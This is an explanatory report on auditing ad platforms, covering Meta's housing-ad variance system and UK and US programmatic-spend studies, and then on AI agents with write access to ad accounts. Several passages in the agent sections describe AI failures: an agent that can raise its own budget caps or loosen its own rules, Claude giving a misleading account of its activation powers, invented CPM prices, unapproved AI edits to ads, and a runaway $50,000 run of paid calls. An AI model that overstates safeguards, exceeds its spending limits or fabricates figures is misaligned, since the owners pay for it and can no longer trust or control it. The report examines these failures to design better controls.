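A holdout test measures what an advertiser's own ads caused, but not whether a platform's software favours some groups of people over others, or how much of the advertiser's money reaches the website that ran the ad. Outside auditors have examined both, with very different access to data. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta had to let an independent reviewer check how it delivered housing ads. In Britain, the advertisers' trade body ISBA and the accounting firm PwC traced ad money through a long chain of companies and relied largely on those companies to cooperate.

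### Neutral targeting, skewed audiences

An advertiser can choose a balanced audience and still have its ad shown mostly to one sex or race. Ali, Korolova and colleagues demonstrated this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and recording who saw them. They gave the ads in each comparison the same target audience, so the differences came from Facebook's delivery system and the market for ads.

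When only the budget changed, men's share of the people who saw an ad fell from more than 55% with a very low budget to less than 45% with a high one. This is probably because advertisers as a whole compete harder to reach women, so a campaign with a small budget loses more of those auctions.

The content of an ad mattered much more. Some bodybuilding ads reached audiences over 80% male, and some cosmetics ads reached audiences over 90% female. To test whether viewers' reactions caused this, the researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" versions differently, which suggests that its software was classifying the pictures and predicting who would respond.

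The same thing happened with job ads. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. The predictions behind an autobidder's bids can differ by sex and race even if no one intends them to.

US law prohibits discrimination in ads for housing, jobs and credit. When the US housing department took action against Facebook in March 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems created discrimination. Within weeks, the experiments by Ali and colleagues provided some evidence that they did, though the researchers could not say how typical their ads were.

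### How Meta measures and narrows the gap

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed a settlement at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid the legal maximum penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System for housing ads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the settlement put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight for the first time.

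The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system weights these people by how many ads they saw, so someone who saw 900 counts three times as much as someone who saw 300. If *E*_g is group *g*'s weighted share of the eligible audience and *D*_g is the group's share of this ad's showings, the variance is

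$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_g \left| E_g - D_g \right| .$$

Suppose a landlord's eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% everyone else, and that the ad's showings are split 32%, 20%, 38% and 10% among the same groups. The variance is half the sum of the differences, 12 + 0 + 12 + 0, or 12%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 12% of the showings from Black users to white users.

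Meta calculates the variance separately for sex and for race. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

Meta applies a multiplier to the landlord's bids to narrow the gap, much as a pacer does to control spending. Meta ranks ads by the bid times the predicted chance of the desired action, plus a quality score. Suppose the landlord bids $2.00 per click, the chance of a click is 4%, and the quality score is worth $0.02. The ad scores $0.10 and loses to a rival that scores $0.11. A multiplier of 1.25 raises the bid to $2.50 and the score to $0.12, so the landlord's ad wins.

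A machine-learning model raises or lowers each bid, depending on which change it predicts would bring the audience closer to the eligible one. It bases this prediction on a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance measurement, and doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta doesn't tell advertisers about the multiplier or its effect on their costs.

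### The targets and the reviewer

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed the targets the two sides had agreed on. The targets set the percentage of housing ads that must have a variance of no more than 10%, and the percentage that must have a variance of no more than 5%. These requirements rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 showings, which are the vast majority, and Meta's later results.

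| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Final target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also passed a slightly easier set of targets that included ads with as few as 300 showings.

The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as independent reviewer. Every four months Meta calculated its own results and sent them to Guidehouse with the underlying totals for each ad. For May to August 2024, Meta reported on 30 September and Guidehouse confirmed compliance on 30 October. Guidehouse recalculated Meta's percentages and found no difference on any target.

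That agreement is limited evidence, because both calculations started from totals that Meta had compiled. If Meta had miscounted who saw the ads, Guidehouse would have reproduced the mistake. Guidehouse couldn't get data on individual users, so it tested Meta's measuring process on artificial data. It found that Meta's sampling of users was consistent with random sampling, but that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race. In the real data, Meta had left out some showings of ads and drawn some samples smaller than intended. Guidehouse calculated that even the largest possible effect of these gaps was smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed.

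### What paired ads revealed

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran six ads in pairs, with one copy labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and the other unlabelled. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta requires the label on real housing ads and can reject those without it. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. There were 36 pairs in all, because each ad had three audiences and separate tests for sex and race.

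The system reduced variance. For race, variance was above 10% for all 18 unlabelled ads and below 10% for all 18 labelled ones. For sex there was little to correct, since 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads were already below 5%. The researchers didn't know Meta's true baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the labelled ads, which probably makes those ads look closer to the baseline than they were. Still, the labelled ads all came within ten percentage points of the same racial mix, even though they included one for golf and one for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women. That would be unlikely if the system had no effect.

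It also made the ads more expensive. On average, the labelled ads reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. A landlord who could have reached 1,000 people for $10 would now pay about $11.20. Guidehouse received no information on costs, so its reports could not have shown this.

Meta can also reduce the gap between two groups by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that was seeing it more, without showing it to more people in the other. With the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the labelled version in four of six comparisons. The researchers reached more people in every group they measured when they divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, than when they spent it on one campaign using Meta's system. Most advertisers couldn't do this because they don't know the race of the people they advertise to,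 but Meta could do it for them using its own estimates.

The official measure has two other gaps. It counts showings instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half the showings, so the ad could have zero variance even though almost everyone who saw it was a man. The measure also counts every ad equally, however often it was shown. In a sample of 32,867 US political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in for housing ads, the 19% shown most often accounted for 78.9% of all showings. A company that had to meet the race target for only 81% of ads could therefore leave out the most-shown ads and correct only about a fifth of the showings. The researchers present this as a loophole and have no evidence that Meta used it. A reviewer could check by comparing how often the passing and failing ads were shown.

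Meta later extended the system to employment and credit ads in the United States and to housing and employment ads in Canada, as announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). It had no legal targets for any of these. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, Black users received 43–44% of the showings. With an employment or credit label the figure was 55–60%, not much below the 60–65% for the unlabelled ad. The test was small, with one ad shown to three audiences. But Meta clearly had the technology to do better on employment and credit ads, and the obvious difference is that a court could enforce the targets for housing.

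### The end of the agreement

Meta's obligations to run the system and pay for a reviewer ended when the agreement expired on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension, and Meta doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it still uses the system for housing ads. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government's promise not to bring a related lawsuit lasted only as long as the agreement.

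The published results stop well before that date. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five reports by Guidehouse. The fifth covers the period up to August 2024, and the department last updated the page in January 2025.

A month before the term ended, Meta still gave housing advertisers reaching people in the US limited or no access to targeting by age, gender or postcode, according to a copy of its help page saved by Conduct Atlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. Those limits don't prevent the skew that Ali and colleagues found, which occurred after the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience.

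Outsiders could repeat the paired ads to find out whether the system still works. At $20 each, the 72 ads in the main test would have cost $1,440.

### Following the money to the publisher

ISBA and PwC studied programmatic advertising, in which software buys space on other companies' websites through a series of intermediaries. To trace the money from advertiser to publisher, an auditor has to find the same ad showing in both companies' records, then subtract the intermediaries' disclosed fees from the difference between what the advertiser paid and what the publisher received.

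In the first study, published in May 2020, publishers received 51% of the advertisers' money and disclosed fees took 34%, as Digiday's *‘Unknown delta’* reported. For every $100 that advertisers spent, that leaves

$$\$100 - \$51 - \$34 = \$15$$

that PwC could not attribute to anyone. The study called this the "unknown delta", and it dominated the news coverage. It isn't proof of theft. An undisclosed fee would produce a gap like this, but so could a currency conversion or two companies recording the same sale differently.

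PwC struggled to get usable records. The study took 18 months, and PwC could match only 12% of the 267 million showings it had identified for 15 advertisers. The World Federation of Advertisers' *UK programmatic audit suggests improvements in online advertising transparency* called that 12% the starker finding. In PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?*, Sam Tomlinson, the firm's lead partner on the study, agreed that the real story was access to data and its quality. PwC could follow money from end to end only where the records matched, so the 15% is weak evidence about the other 88% of showings. The companies whose records couldn't be matched may well have had larger gaps.

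Advertisers, publishers, agencies and technology firms then set up a joint taskforce to fix the records. According to the law firm Wiggin, the taskforce produced a toolkit for auditors that included a standard letter giving permission for an audit. ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* reports that it took half as long as the first study and matched far more of the ad impressions.

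| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | 15 | 11 |
| Duration | 18 months | 9 months |
| Showings matched | 12% | 58% |
| Spending unexplained | 15% | 3% |

ISBA attributes the faster work to better access to data, and the higher match rate to more standardised records. It also reported an 8% rise in the share of spending that reached publishers. AdExchanger's *Ad Tech Is Actually Doing Better On Programmatic Transparency* reports that the second study covered 1.3 billion ad impressions on several large trading platforms, including Google's.

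The fall from 15% to 3% doesn't mean that advertisers got 12% of their money back. If an intermediary had been secretly keeping $5 of every $100 and then began listing it as a fee, the unexplained amount would fall by $5 and the publisher would receive nothing more. The two studies also covered different groups of advertisers, and those that volunteer for an audit may manage their spending more carefully than most. But even if the money were divided exactly as before, an advertiser can negotiate over a fee once it knows about it.

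### What share buys an ad that someone could see

Money that reaches a publisher may still buy very little. Digiday pointed out that the first British study didn't account for fraud or for ads that never appeared on a user's screen. The US Association of National Advertisers (ANA) tries to measure these losses in a quarterly benchmark, which uses log data on individual ad showings from leading advertisers and platforms, according to ANA (2025).

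According to Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), 45.1% of programmatic spending in the second quarter of 2026 went to ad showings that were free of fraud, could be measured for visibility, were in fact visible, and didn't appear on sites made mainly to carry ads. That was a record, up from 43.3% in the first quarter. The ANA had put the figure at 39% in November 2025. Fiducia is one of the ANA's partners in producing the benchmark.

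The remaining 54.9% includes fees for services the advertisers may have wanted, so not all of it is waste. The 45.1% isn't comparable to the 51% that publishers received in the British study, because the British study counted all the money that reached a publisher, while the ANA counts only money that paid for showings that pass its quality tests.

Averages also hide large differences between advertisers. ANA (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026, the stronger half got 54.0% of their spending into qualifying showings and the weaker half 32.1%, the widest gap the benchmark had recorded. On a $100,000 budget, the difference is $21,900. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to quality. The weaker half lost more than twice as much money to showings that weren't visible or couldn't be measured. An advertiser that knows where it is losing money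 can exclude those sites or suppliers before the next quarter. By November 2025, half the participants had direct contracts with suppliers, which makes it easier to demand data from them.

### What gives an auditor something to check

Guidehouse could declare that Meta had passed because the parties to the settlement had agreed on a formula and a threshold in advance. PwC had no such standard. A 15% gap embarrassed the industry, but no one had promised to keep it below a set level. However, a company can build its system around an agreed formula. Meta's system lowers the variance in ad impressions, as the settlement requires, but it doesn't have to make the ads reach more people.

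Guidehouse's right to information had the same limits as the formula. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to provide whatever was necessary to verify the agreed targets. If Meta and Guidehouse disagreed about what was necessary, they had ten business days to resolve it. The government and Meta then had another twenty, after which the court would decide. PwC might have finished its first study much sooner with that power. But Guidehouse could hardly have used it to demand data on what advertisers paid, since no target depended on cost.

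A later Meta settlement, the August 2026 agreement on teenagers' use of social media, will give an independent auditor more access. The auditor will have access to relevant data, systems, records and staff, except for legally privileged material, and most of the settlement's obligations will last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). An auditor who can question engineers and inspect the system may find problems that the agreed measurements miss.

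PwC had weaker legal backing than Guidehouse but a better kind of evidence. It could compare the buyer's record of an ad with the seller's, and the two companies had no obvious reason to make the same mistake. Guidehouse had only Meta's records. On a platform that owns the ad space, runs the auction and places the bids, no second company has a full record of who saw an ad. Test ads partly make up for this because the researchers who run them know what they paid and which audience they chose, but they still depend on the platform's reports for the results. Because Meta doesn't report viewers' race, Imana and colleagues had to build their audiences from North Carolina voter records so that a viewer's location indicated race.

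Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, an obvious reason for suspicion. As partial protection, the settlement required the Justice Department's consent to the choice, had a court choose if the two sides couldn't agree, and made the firm disclose any work for either side in the previous five years. Guidehouse's reliance on Meta's data was probably a bigger weakness than its reliance on Meta's money, because a reviewer paid entirely by the government would have found the same zero difference from the same totals.

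Repeated measurement helped in all these cases. Because Guidehouse reported every four months, Meta couldn't pass once and then let the system deteriorate unnoticed. PwC's second study showed that the industry could fix its records. Quarterly figures let the ANA's participants see whether dropping a supplier made a difference.

### One measure at a time, and late

A good result on one measure is not evidence of a good result on the others. Meta could pass every variance test while raising what landlords pay, and a change to auction prices like the ones Google did not disclose might not affect the variance. An ad impression can meet all the ANA's conditions and still go to someone who was going to buy anyway. The settlement's formula also covered only housing. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), by three of the researchers who later ran the paired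 tests, names insurance, education and healthcare as other areas where skewed delivery may be unlawful in the United States.

Audits are also slow. Meta's system adjusts bids while an ad is running, and in the paired tests it began to have an effect within a few hours, but Guidehouse checked the results months later. Suppose a fault had started skewing housing ads on 1 May 2024 and Meta had missed its targets from then on. Guidehouse would have reported the first failure at the end of October. The settlement's procedure for missed targets allowed a formal dispute only after two failed periods in a row, so the government would have had to wait for the next report, around the start of March 2025. It would then have had to give Meta at least 60 days to resolve the problem before going to court. By then, about a year after the first skewed ads, landlords would long since have let most of the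 homes in them.

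## Language-model agents with access to ad accounts

On 29 April 2026, Meta began letting outside AI agents create and edit campaigns in advertisers' accounts. These agents run on general-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, that can call software tools as well as write text. An advertiser can now type "get me more sales before the holidays" into a chat window, and the agent can change the account's budgets and limits.

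The agent sets the goal and the limits, and the platform's autobidder places the bids, so two layers of software now stand between the owner and the auction. Suppose the shoe retailer has a Meta campaign with a daily budget of $100 and a cost cap of $20 per sale. The agent responds to the request for more sales by raising the budget to $300 and the cap to $30. The autobidder works correctly and stays within both new limits, but the campaign can now spend up to $2,100 a week instead of $700.

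When Meta's cost caps apparently failed in April 2023, advertisers still had the budget caps they had set themselves. But if an agent can raise both kinds of cap, neither one limits what it can spend.

Agents connect to ad accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. A platform runs or publishes an MCP server, which offers a list of tools that any compatible agent can use once a user has signed in. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) lists official servers from Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X, plus one that Pinterest has announced but not released. Some only let an agent read the account. According to Snap's *Ads MCP*, for example, an agent can't create, update or delete anything. Meta, X and Google each let an agent make some changes to the account, but they differ in which changes they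 allow.

### Meta's pause covers only new campaigns

Meta gave agents write access from the first day, whereas Amazon and Google had started with servers meant mainly for reading data, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). An agent can create campaigns, ads, and ad sets, which hold the targeting and budget for a group of ads. Meta's *Ad creation and management* explains that all three start paused, so they spend nothing at first.

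The same list includes tools for editing existing campaigns and activating paused ones. *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude*, a guide on Jon Loomer's advertising site, mentions budgets and targeting among the things an agent can edit. Creating new campaigns as paused therefore doesn't protect campaigns that are already running. If the agent mistakenly creates a new campaign with a budget of $1,000 a day, the campaign waits until someone activates it. If the agent makes the same mistake on the retailer's live $100 campaign, Meta may spend up to $1,750 that day. An error early on a Friday could cost up to $5,250 by Monday morning, compared with at most $525 on the old budget.

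Confusing units could cause an error of this kind. Meta also released a command-line tool for developers and agents in April. *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent or developer enters "5000" to set a daily budget of 50.00. An agent that entered the same number in a tool that counts whole dollars would set a budget of $5,000.

Even for new campaigns, the pause doesn't guarantee that a person approves the spending. The agent can call the activation tool itself, and Meta relies on the AI client, the app in which the agent runs, to prompt the user for confirmation first. Since July, any developer with a Meta app has been able to connect their own client, and some clients may do this less reliably than others. The command-line tool has options that suppress all prompts, because Meta designed it to run unattended as well as interactively.

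The agent may give users the wrong idea of this safeguard. *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* quotes Claude's lightly edited answer to a question about what the connection could do: "Nothing goes live without you flipping the switch in Ads Manager." In the next sentence, Claude said it could activate campaigns on request.

Meta has a stronger control, called rules, which can let an agent read results from an ad account while barring it from changing budgets, campaigns or ads, according to *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026). An owner can start with a read-only or approval-required setting and loosen it later. Owners once had to set these rules one account at a time, but developers can now set them across many accounts through Meta's Marketing API, the interface that outside software uses to manage ads. A developer who does this should keep the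 API credentials away from the agent, which might otherwise be able to loosen its own rules. Meta describes these as rules for the MCP server, so they may not bind an agent that uses the command-line tool.

Without such rules, the agent can have broad access. The guide on Loomer's site warns that the agent inherits all of the user's account access, which for an agency employee may include many clients' accounts. Meta's *Get started* tells developers who generate an access token by hand to grant seven permissions, including management of ads, catalogues and business accounts. An agent that only writes weekly reports needs much less access.

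Meta's server also gives an agent access to the account's activity log, which matches the campaign history that people see in Ads Manager, according to Meta's *Ads MCP Server*. The retailer could use this log to find out when a budget changed and restore the old figure, though that wouldn't recover any money already spent. Because the agent acts under a user's sign-in, a log that recorded only the user's name couldn't distinguish the agent's edits from the employee's. Meta's *llms.txt for developers.facebook.com* asks agents to include their name and version in every request, and recommends naming the model too. These details help Meta trace agents that identify themselves honestly.

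### X's growing list of tools

X launched its server on 24 August 2026 with 23 tools, ten of which could change an account. Those ten could create, update and activate campaigns, change who saw the ads, and write and promote posts. In its announcement, X mentioned pausing weak ads and adjusting budgets. The budget, schedule and pacing belong to the "line item", a unit within a campaign, and an agent can update line items that are already running.

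New campaigns and line items start paused on X too. Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, describes this as a middle position between Google's and Meta's because the most consequential action requires a human step. But activation is one of the ten write tools, so the human step exists only if the client requires it, which makes X's design very close to Meta's. An agent can also do damage without spending anything. If it paused the retailer's best line item on the Friday after Thanksgiving, the retailer would lose sales.

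An owner can make the agent read-only at sign-in by leaving out the ads.write permission, which causes the write tools to fail with an error. But the owner has to choose this restriction. According to X, Grok's website fills in the permissions from the server's list, and the user must delete any that aren't needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also requests all the permissions the server lists unless the user edits a configuration file.

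X's access tokens last about two hours. X advises users always to add another permission that lets the client renew them, which is convenient for long-running work. Without that permission, an owner would have to sign in again every two hours, but a forgotten agent would lose its access the same day.

X now documents 74 tools, more than three times as many as in August. The write permission covers a category of actions rather than individual tools, so an owner who granted it at launch may have given the agent powers that were added later. None of the 23 original tools could show a history of changes or reverse one. To undo an agent's edit, an owner would have needed a record of the earlier settings, which a client could save before each change.

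### Google's four write tools

Google has been the most cautious of the three. Version 0.0.6 of its server, released on 2 November 2026, was the first that could write to an account. Of its four write tools, one creates assets such as images, links and text, one uploads videos to YouTube, and two manage labels. An agent can't use the server to change campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*).

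None of the four tools attaches a new asset to a campaign, so a new image shouldn't appear in a running ad until someone adds it by other means. The label tools, however, can attach labels to running campaigns. Labels are tags for organising an account, but scripts can act on them. If the retailer has a script that doubles the budget of any campaign labelled "holiday", an agent that attached the label to the wrong campaign would cause that campaign's budget to double, even though the agent has no permission to change budgets.

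Google also requires two steps for each write. The agent first makes a dry run, which proposes the change without carrying it out, and then confirms it with a checksum, a short code that lets software check that the confirmed change matches the proposed one. These steps don't protect against a bad proposal if the same agent makes and confirms it, so the client still has to show the proposed change to a person. Most mistakes with these tools would be easy to reverse. For instance, the agent can remove a label, and uploaded videos are unlisted by default.

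The release exposed a weakness in how companies approve such tools. Google had described its server as read-only since October 2025, and its guide still did so when version 0.0.6 appeared. The new tools are on by default, though an owner can switch them off in a configuration file. Google's installation instructions fetch the software from its public code repository without specifying a version. An agency could therefore have approved a read-only server in October, followed the same instructions in November, and installed one that could make changes. Google did not announce the release, so the agency would have had to check the list of tools or the release notes to find out.

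An agent may also have a way into a Google account that bypasses the server. The same guide recommends a companion plugin for coding agents, the Developer Assistant, which can generate scripts that change an account. If an agent can run such a script with the retailer's credentials, it can change a budget even though the MCP server has no tool for that.

| | Meta | X | Google, version 0.0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
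| Budget of a running campaign | Agent can change it | Agent can change it | No tool |
| New campaigns | Start paused | Start paused | No tool |
| Activating a paused campaign | Agent has a tool | Agent has a tool | No tool |
| How the owner can restrict writing | Rules for each account | Leave out a permission at sign-in | Turn off write tools in a file |
| Help with checking or tracing changes | Activity log | No history tool among the first 23 | Dry run and checksum before each change |

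### Edits that come too soon

An agent can harm a campaign with many small edits as well as one large one. When an advertiser substantially changes an ad set's budget, bidding, audience or content, Meta's system can return to the learning phase, which typically lasts until the campaign gets 50 of the results it is optimising for. If the retailer spends $100 a day on ads and $20 per sale, it gets five sales a day and needs ten days to finish the phase. An agent that makes a substantial change every Monday would keep the campaign in that phase permanently. Reversing a bad edit may also restart the phase, because the reversal is itself an edit.

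The agent is also likely to act on incomplete data. Suppose $100 spent on Monday eventually produces five sales, but only two have arrived by Tuesday morning because customers often wait a few days before buying. The agent calculates a cost of $50 per sale and cuts the budget, although the true cost is $20. By Friday the missing sales have appeared, and the agent raises the budget again. It has made two unnecessary changes, each of which may have disturbed the autobidder. People make this mistake too, but an agent can make it more often because it can check and adjust the account every hour.

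A simple remedy is to have the agent judge only spending old enough for most of the resulting sales to have come in. For the retailer, that might mean ignoring the last three days. PPC Land reported that a Meta employee who works with advertisers recommended something similar when announcing the connectors on LinkedIn, saying that users should remind their agents about the learning phase. Experienced ad buyers already know about this phase, but a general-purpose agent may need to be told. Software outside the agent could also enforce a limit of one budget change a week, which would hold even if the agent forgot or misread the reminder.

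### Invented prices

On Meta or Google, the auction sets the price. An agent that buys ad space directly from publishers may have to collect and compare sellers' prices, and a language model can produce a plausible CPM (price per thousand showings) that no seller has quoted. Suppose the agent plans two million showings at an invented CPM of $8, for $16,000. If the seller's real CPM is $14, the same order costs $28,000, or the $16,000 budget buys about 1.14 million showings.

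IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, addressed invented CPMs in version 2.3 of its Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). That version has a price-provenance field that records where a price came from, so software can tell a seller's quote from a model's guess. Deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always produces the same output from the same input, handles the steps that commit money. A person has to approve any deal that falls outside set values. AAMP 2.3 also has a check on vendors, but it is off by default.

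The provenance field is useful only if ordinary code fills it in from the seller's reply, because a model that can invent a price can also invent its source. The code that commits the money then has to reject any price without a genuine quote. Deterministic code will still carry out a wrong instruction, so if the model submits an order for twenty million showings instead of two million at a genuine price, the provenance check will pass.

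That leaves the approval threshold to catch the error, but a threshold on individual deals can miss a large total. If a company requires approval for any deal above $10,000, an agent could place ten deals of $9,000 each without anyone reviewing them. This could happen even if the agent wasn't trying to evade the rule, because its plan might simply spread a campaign over ten publishers. A threshold on total commitments over a day or a week closes this gap.

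Meta's engineers reached a similar conclusion about using less language-model judgment. Rijo reported that three of them wrote that one internal agent "worked in demos" but started hallucinating in production. They replaced it with a deterministic program of 1,300 lines that hands work to 14 specialised agents. Only one of the procedure's seven steps now uses a language model's reasoning. About two-thirds of the changes the new system proposes go through without significant human edits.

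IAB Tech Lab announced AAMP 3.0 in September 2026. Its main addition is OpenProposal, a common format for sellers to describe their ad space and respond to a buyer's brief, so that buying agents can read and evaluate the offers. A structured offer gives the agent less reason to guess at a price. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* that version 3.0 is still a draft for public comment. A product executive at Onetag, an ad exchange company working to adopt AAMP, describes approval gates and pricing verification for certain commercial actions.

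Six advertising companies, including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic, launched the rival Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025, before AAMP started. Like AAMP, which comes from the standards body IAB Tech Lab, AdCP is meant to give buying and selling agents a common language. Large buyers are already choosing between the two to some extent. WPP Media, for example, has built its buying agent on IAB Tech Lab's frameworks. While both protocols are in use, a buyer can't rely on AAMP's price checks for an offer that arrives through AdCP, so it would need its own check on every route by which the agent can commit money.

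### What advertisers report so far

Agencies say they use agents cautiously. At a panel hosted by the ad exchange Index Exchange (recap published in November 2026), Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media said that no task should be fully autonomous. She described a setup in which one agent builds a campaign, a second checks it against the rules, and a person gives final approval. Soren Godfrey of Omnicom said that the most sophisticated buyers start agents on low-risk work, such as finding ad space, before letting them make budget decisions.

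A good test of such claims, which Brinsa proposes, is whether the campaign can go live before the person approves it. If it can, the approval is a company policy that the software doesn't enforce. Brinsa applies the same reasoning to money, counting a spending cap in the platform that carries out the purchase as a control but an instruction to stay within budget as only a request. On Meta or X, though, a cap on a single campaign is a control only if the agent lacks permission to raise it.

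The evidence of benefits is thin. Jen Scheel of Dentsu told the panel about a pilot of one buying platform's agent, which, according to the recap, improved the cost per booking by about 40%. She was also quoted as saying that the team could work 40% faster, but the recap doesn't explain how the two figures relate or what the comparison was. Tyler DeNicola of DIRECTV Advertising said the field was too new for clear results. Faster access to information is better documented. The co-founder of the software company AdManage reported that an agent found all 270 ads in a Meta account in 2.4 seconds and reviewed performance trends in 1.3 seconds. But he was quoted in Meta's own announcement, and reading data is much safer than changing budgets.

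Advertisers initially worried about Meta as much as about the agents. Before the launch, some had reported that Meta shut down their accounts after they connected unapproved AI tools, and one commenter called the new connectors worthless unless Meta clarified its policy. David Herrmann, who had complained about Meta's errors in the 2025 holiday season, asked whether an agent would warn him of bugs in Meta's system. The Meta client partner replied that an agent "could flag things to you".

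The client partner also suggested that advertisers would no longer need manual rules. But it would be a mistake to drop the rules that pause a campaign when spending is high and sales are low. Such a rule does one thing predictably. An agent may notice more kinds of trouble, but it can also explain away a real problem. An advertiser can use an agent to investigate odd results and still rely on the rule to stop the spending.

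None of these practitioners described a large loss caused by an agent with write access. That is weak evidence that the agents are safe, since the tools are new, agencies have little reason to publicise a costly mistake, and several of the reports come from companies that sell or use the technology. The guide on Loomer's site recommends starting with reporting and troubleshooting, where an error does little harm unless someone acts on it.

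### Discounts nobody approved

Meta's own AI tools can change an advertiser's ads even if the advertiser connects no outside agent. The unapproved discounts that the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen discovered in ads from autumn 2026 were real offers. According to Hutchinson, Meta's software had detected them on a shop's website and displayed them in a copy of an ad, even though promotions were turned off in the original. The advertiser could stop this with a separate setting in Commerce Manager, Meta's tool for managing shops and catalogues.

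Suppose the shoe retailer meant a $20 discount on boots only for newsletter subscribers. If Meta shows the offer to everyone and the retailer honours it on 300 pairs, the retailer gives up $6,000, before counting any extra sales the offer brings in. The retailer had made the right choice on the original ad, but it didn't carry over to the copy. This matters more once agents can edit accounts, because copying and varying a successful ad set is one of the first tasks people suggest for them, and an agent could make fifty copies in the time a person takes to check the settings on one.

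Staff at Bookshop.org, which sells books online, discovered a picture in one of their Meta ads that none of them had created. It came from a generative AI feature that an update to their account had switched on. The agency Exverus said that Meta's AI had translated text, added links and generated images, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had turned the features on. The agency pulled live ads to remove the changes.

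Meta's revised Commercial Terms make advertisers solely responsible for AI edits to their ads, even when Meta itself turned the feature on. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) relays the wording from Adweek, a trade magazine. The earlier terms also made advertisers responsible for AI output, but on the assumption that they had chosen to use the tools. The new section states that Meta's AI "may make mistakes" and assigns "any and all risks" to the advertiser.

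Meta announced that the new terms would take effect on 30 October 2026. The previous version, in force since March 2024, didn't mention AI. Advertisers don't have to sign anything, because continuing to use Meta's products for business after notice of an update counts as agreement. Those who disagree can stop using them. Rijo cautions in his other article on the terms that he couldn't check Adweek's quotations against Meta's preview of the text. He also cautions that the claim that the change shifts "100%" of liability comes from an outside company, not from the contract.

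The new section adds to Meta's existing protections. Its terms already cap its liability at $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and require advertisers to cover third-party claims against Meta. For a retailer spending $100 a day, the cap is about $36,500, well above the $6,000 lost on the boots, so the retailer's difficulty would be getting Meta to accept responsibility for any of the loss.

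An outside agent makes the cause of a loss harder to trace. Suppose the retailer tells Claude to duplicate its best ad, and Meta's AI then adds the subscriber discount to the duplicate. Claude did what the retailer asked, and under Meta's terms the retailer bears the risk of the discount. The discount would probably raise sales, so the campaign's report would look better than usual. An agent that judged the campaign by that report might well raise the campaign's budget.

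## Which controls carry over to other agents with budgets

In 2026, AI agents outside advertising also ran up large bills, mostly for computing power and the language models they run on. Those cases offer a way to test whether the controls that would have helped advertisers would also help the owners of other agents.

### Four bills

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes an agent that reconciled anomalies in a global financial-services company's accounts. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services at about $3.30 each and spending about $50,000 in under an hour. Nobody had attacked the agent. Churchill (2026) summarises the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls,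 a $50,000 bill*.

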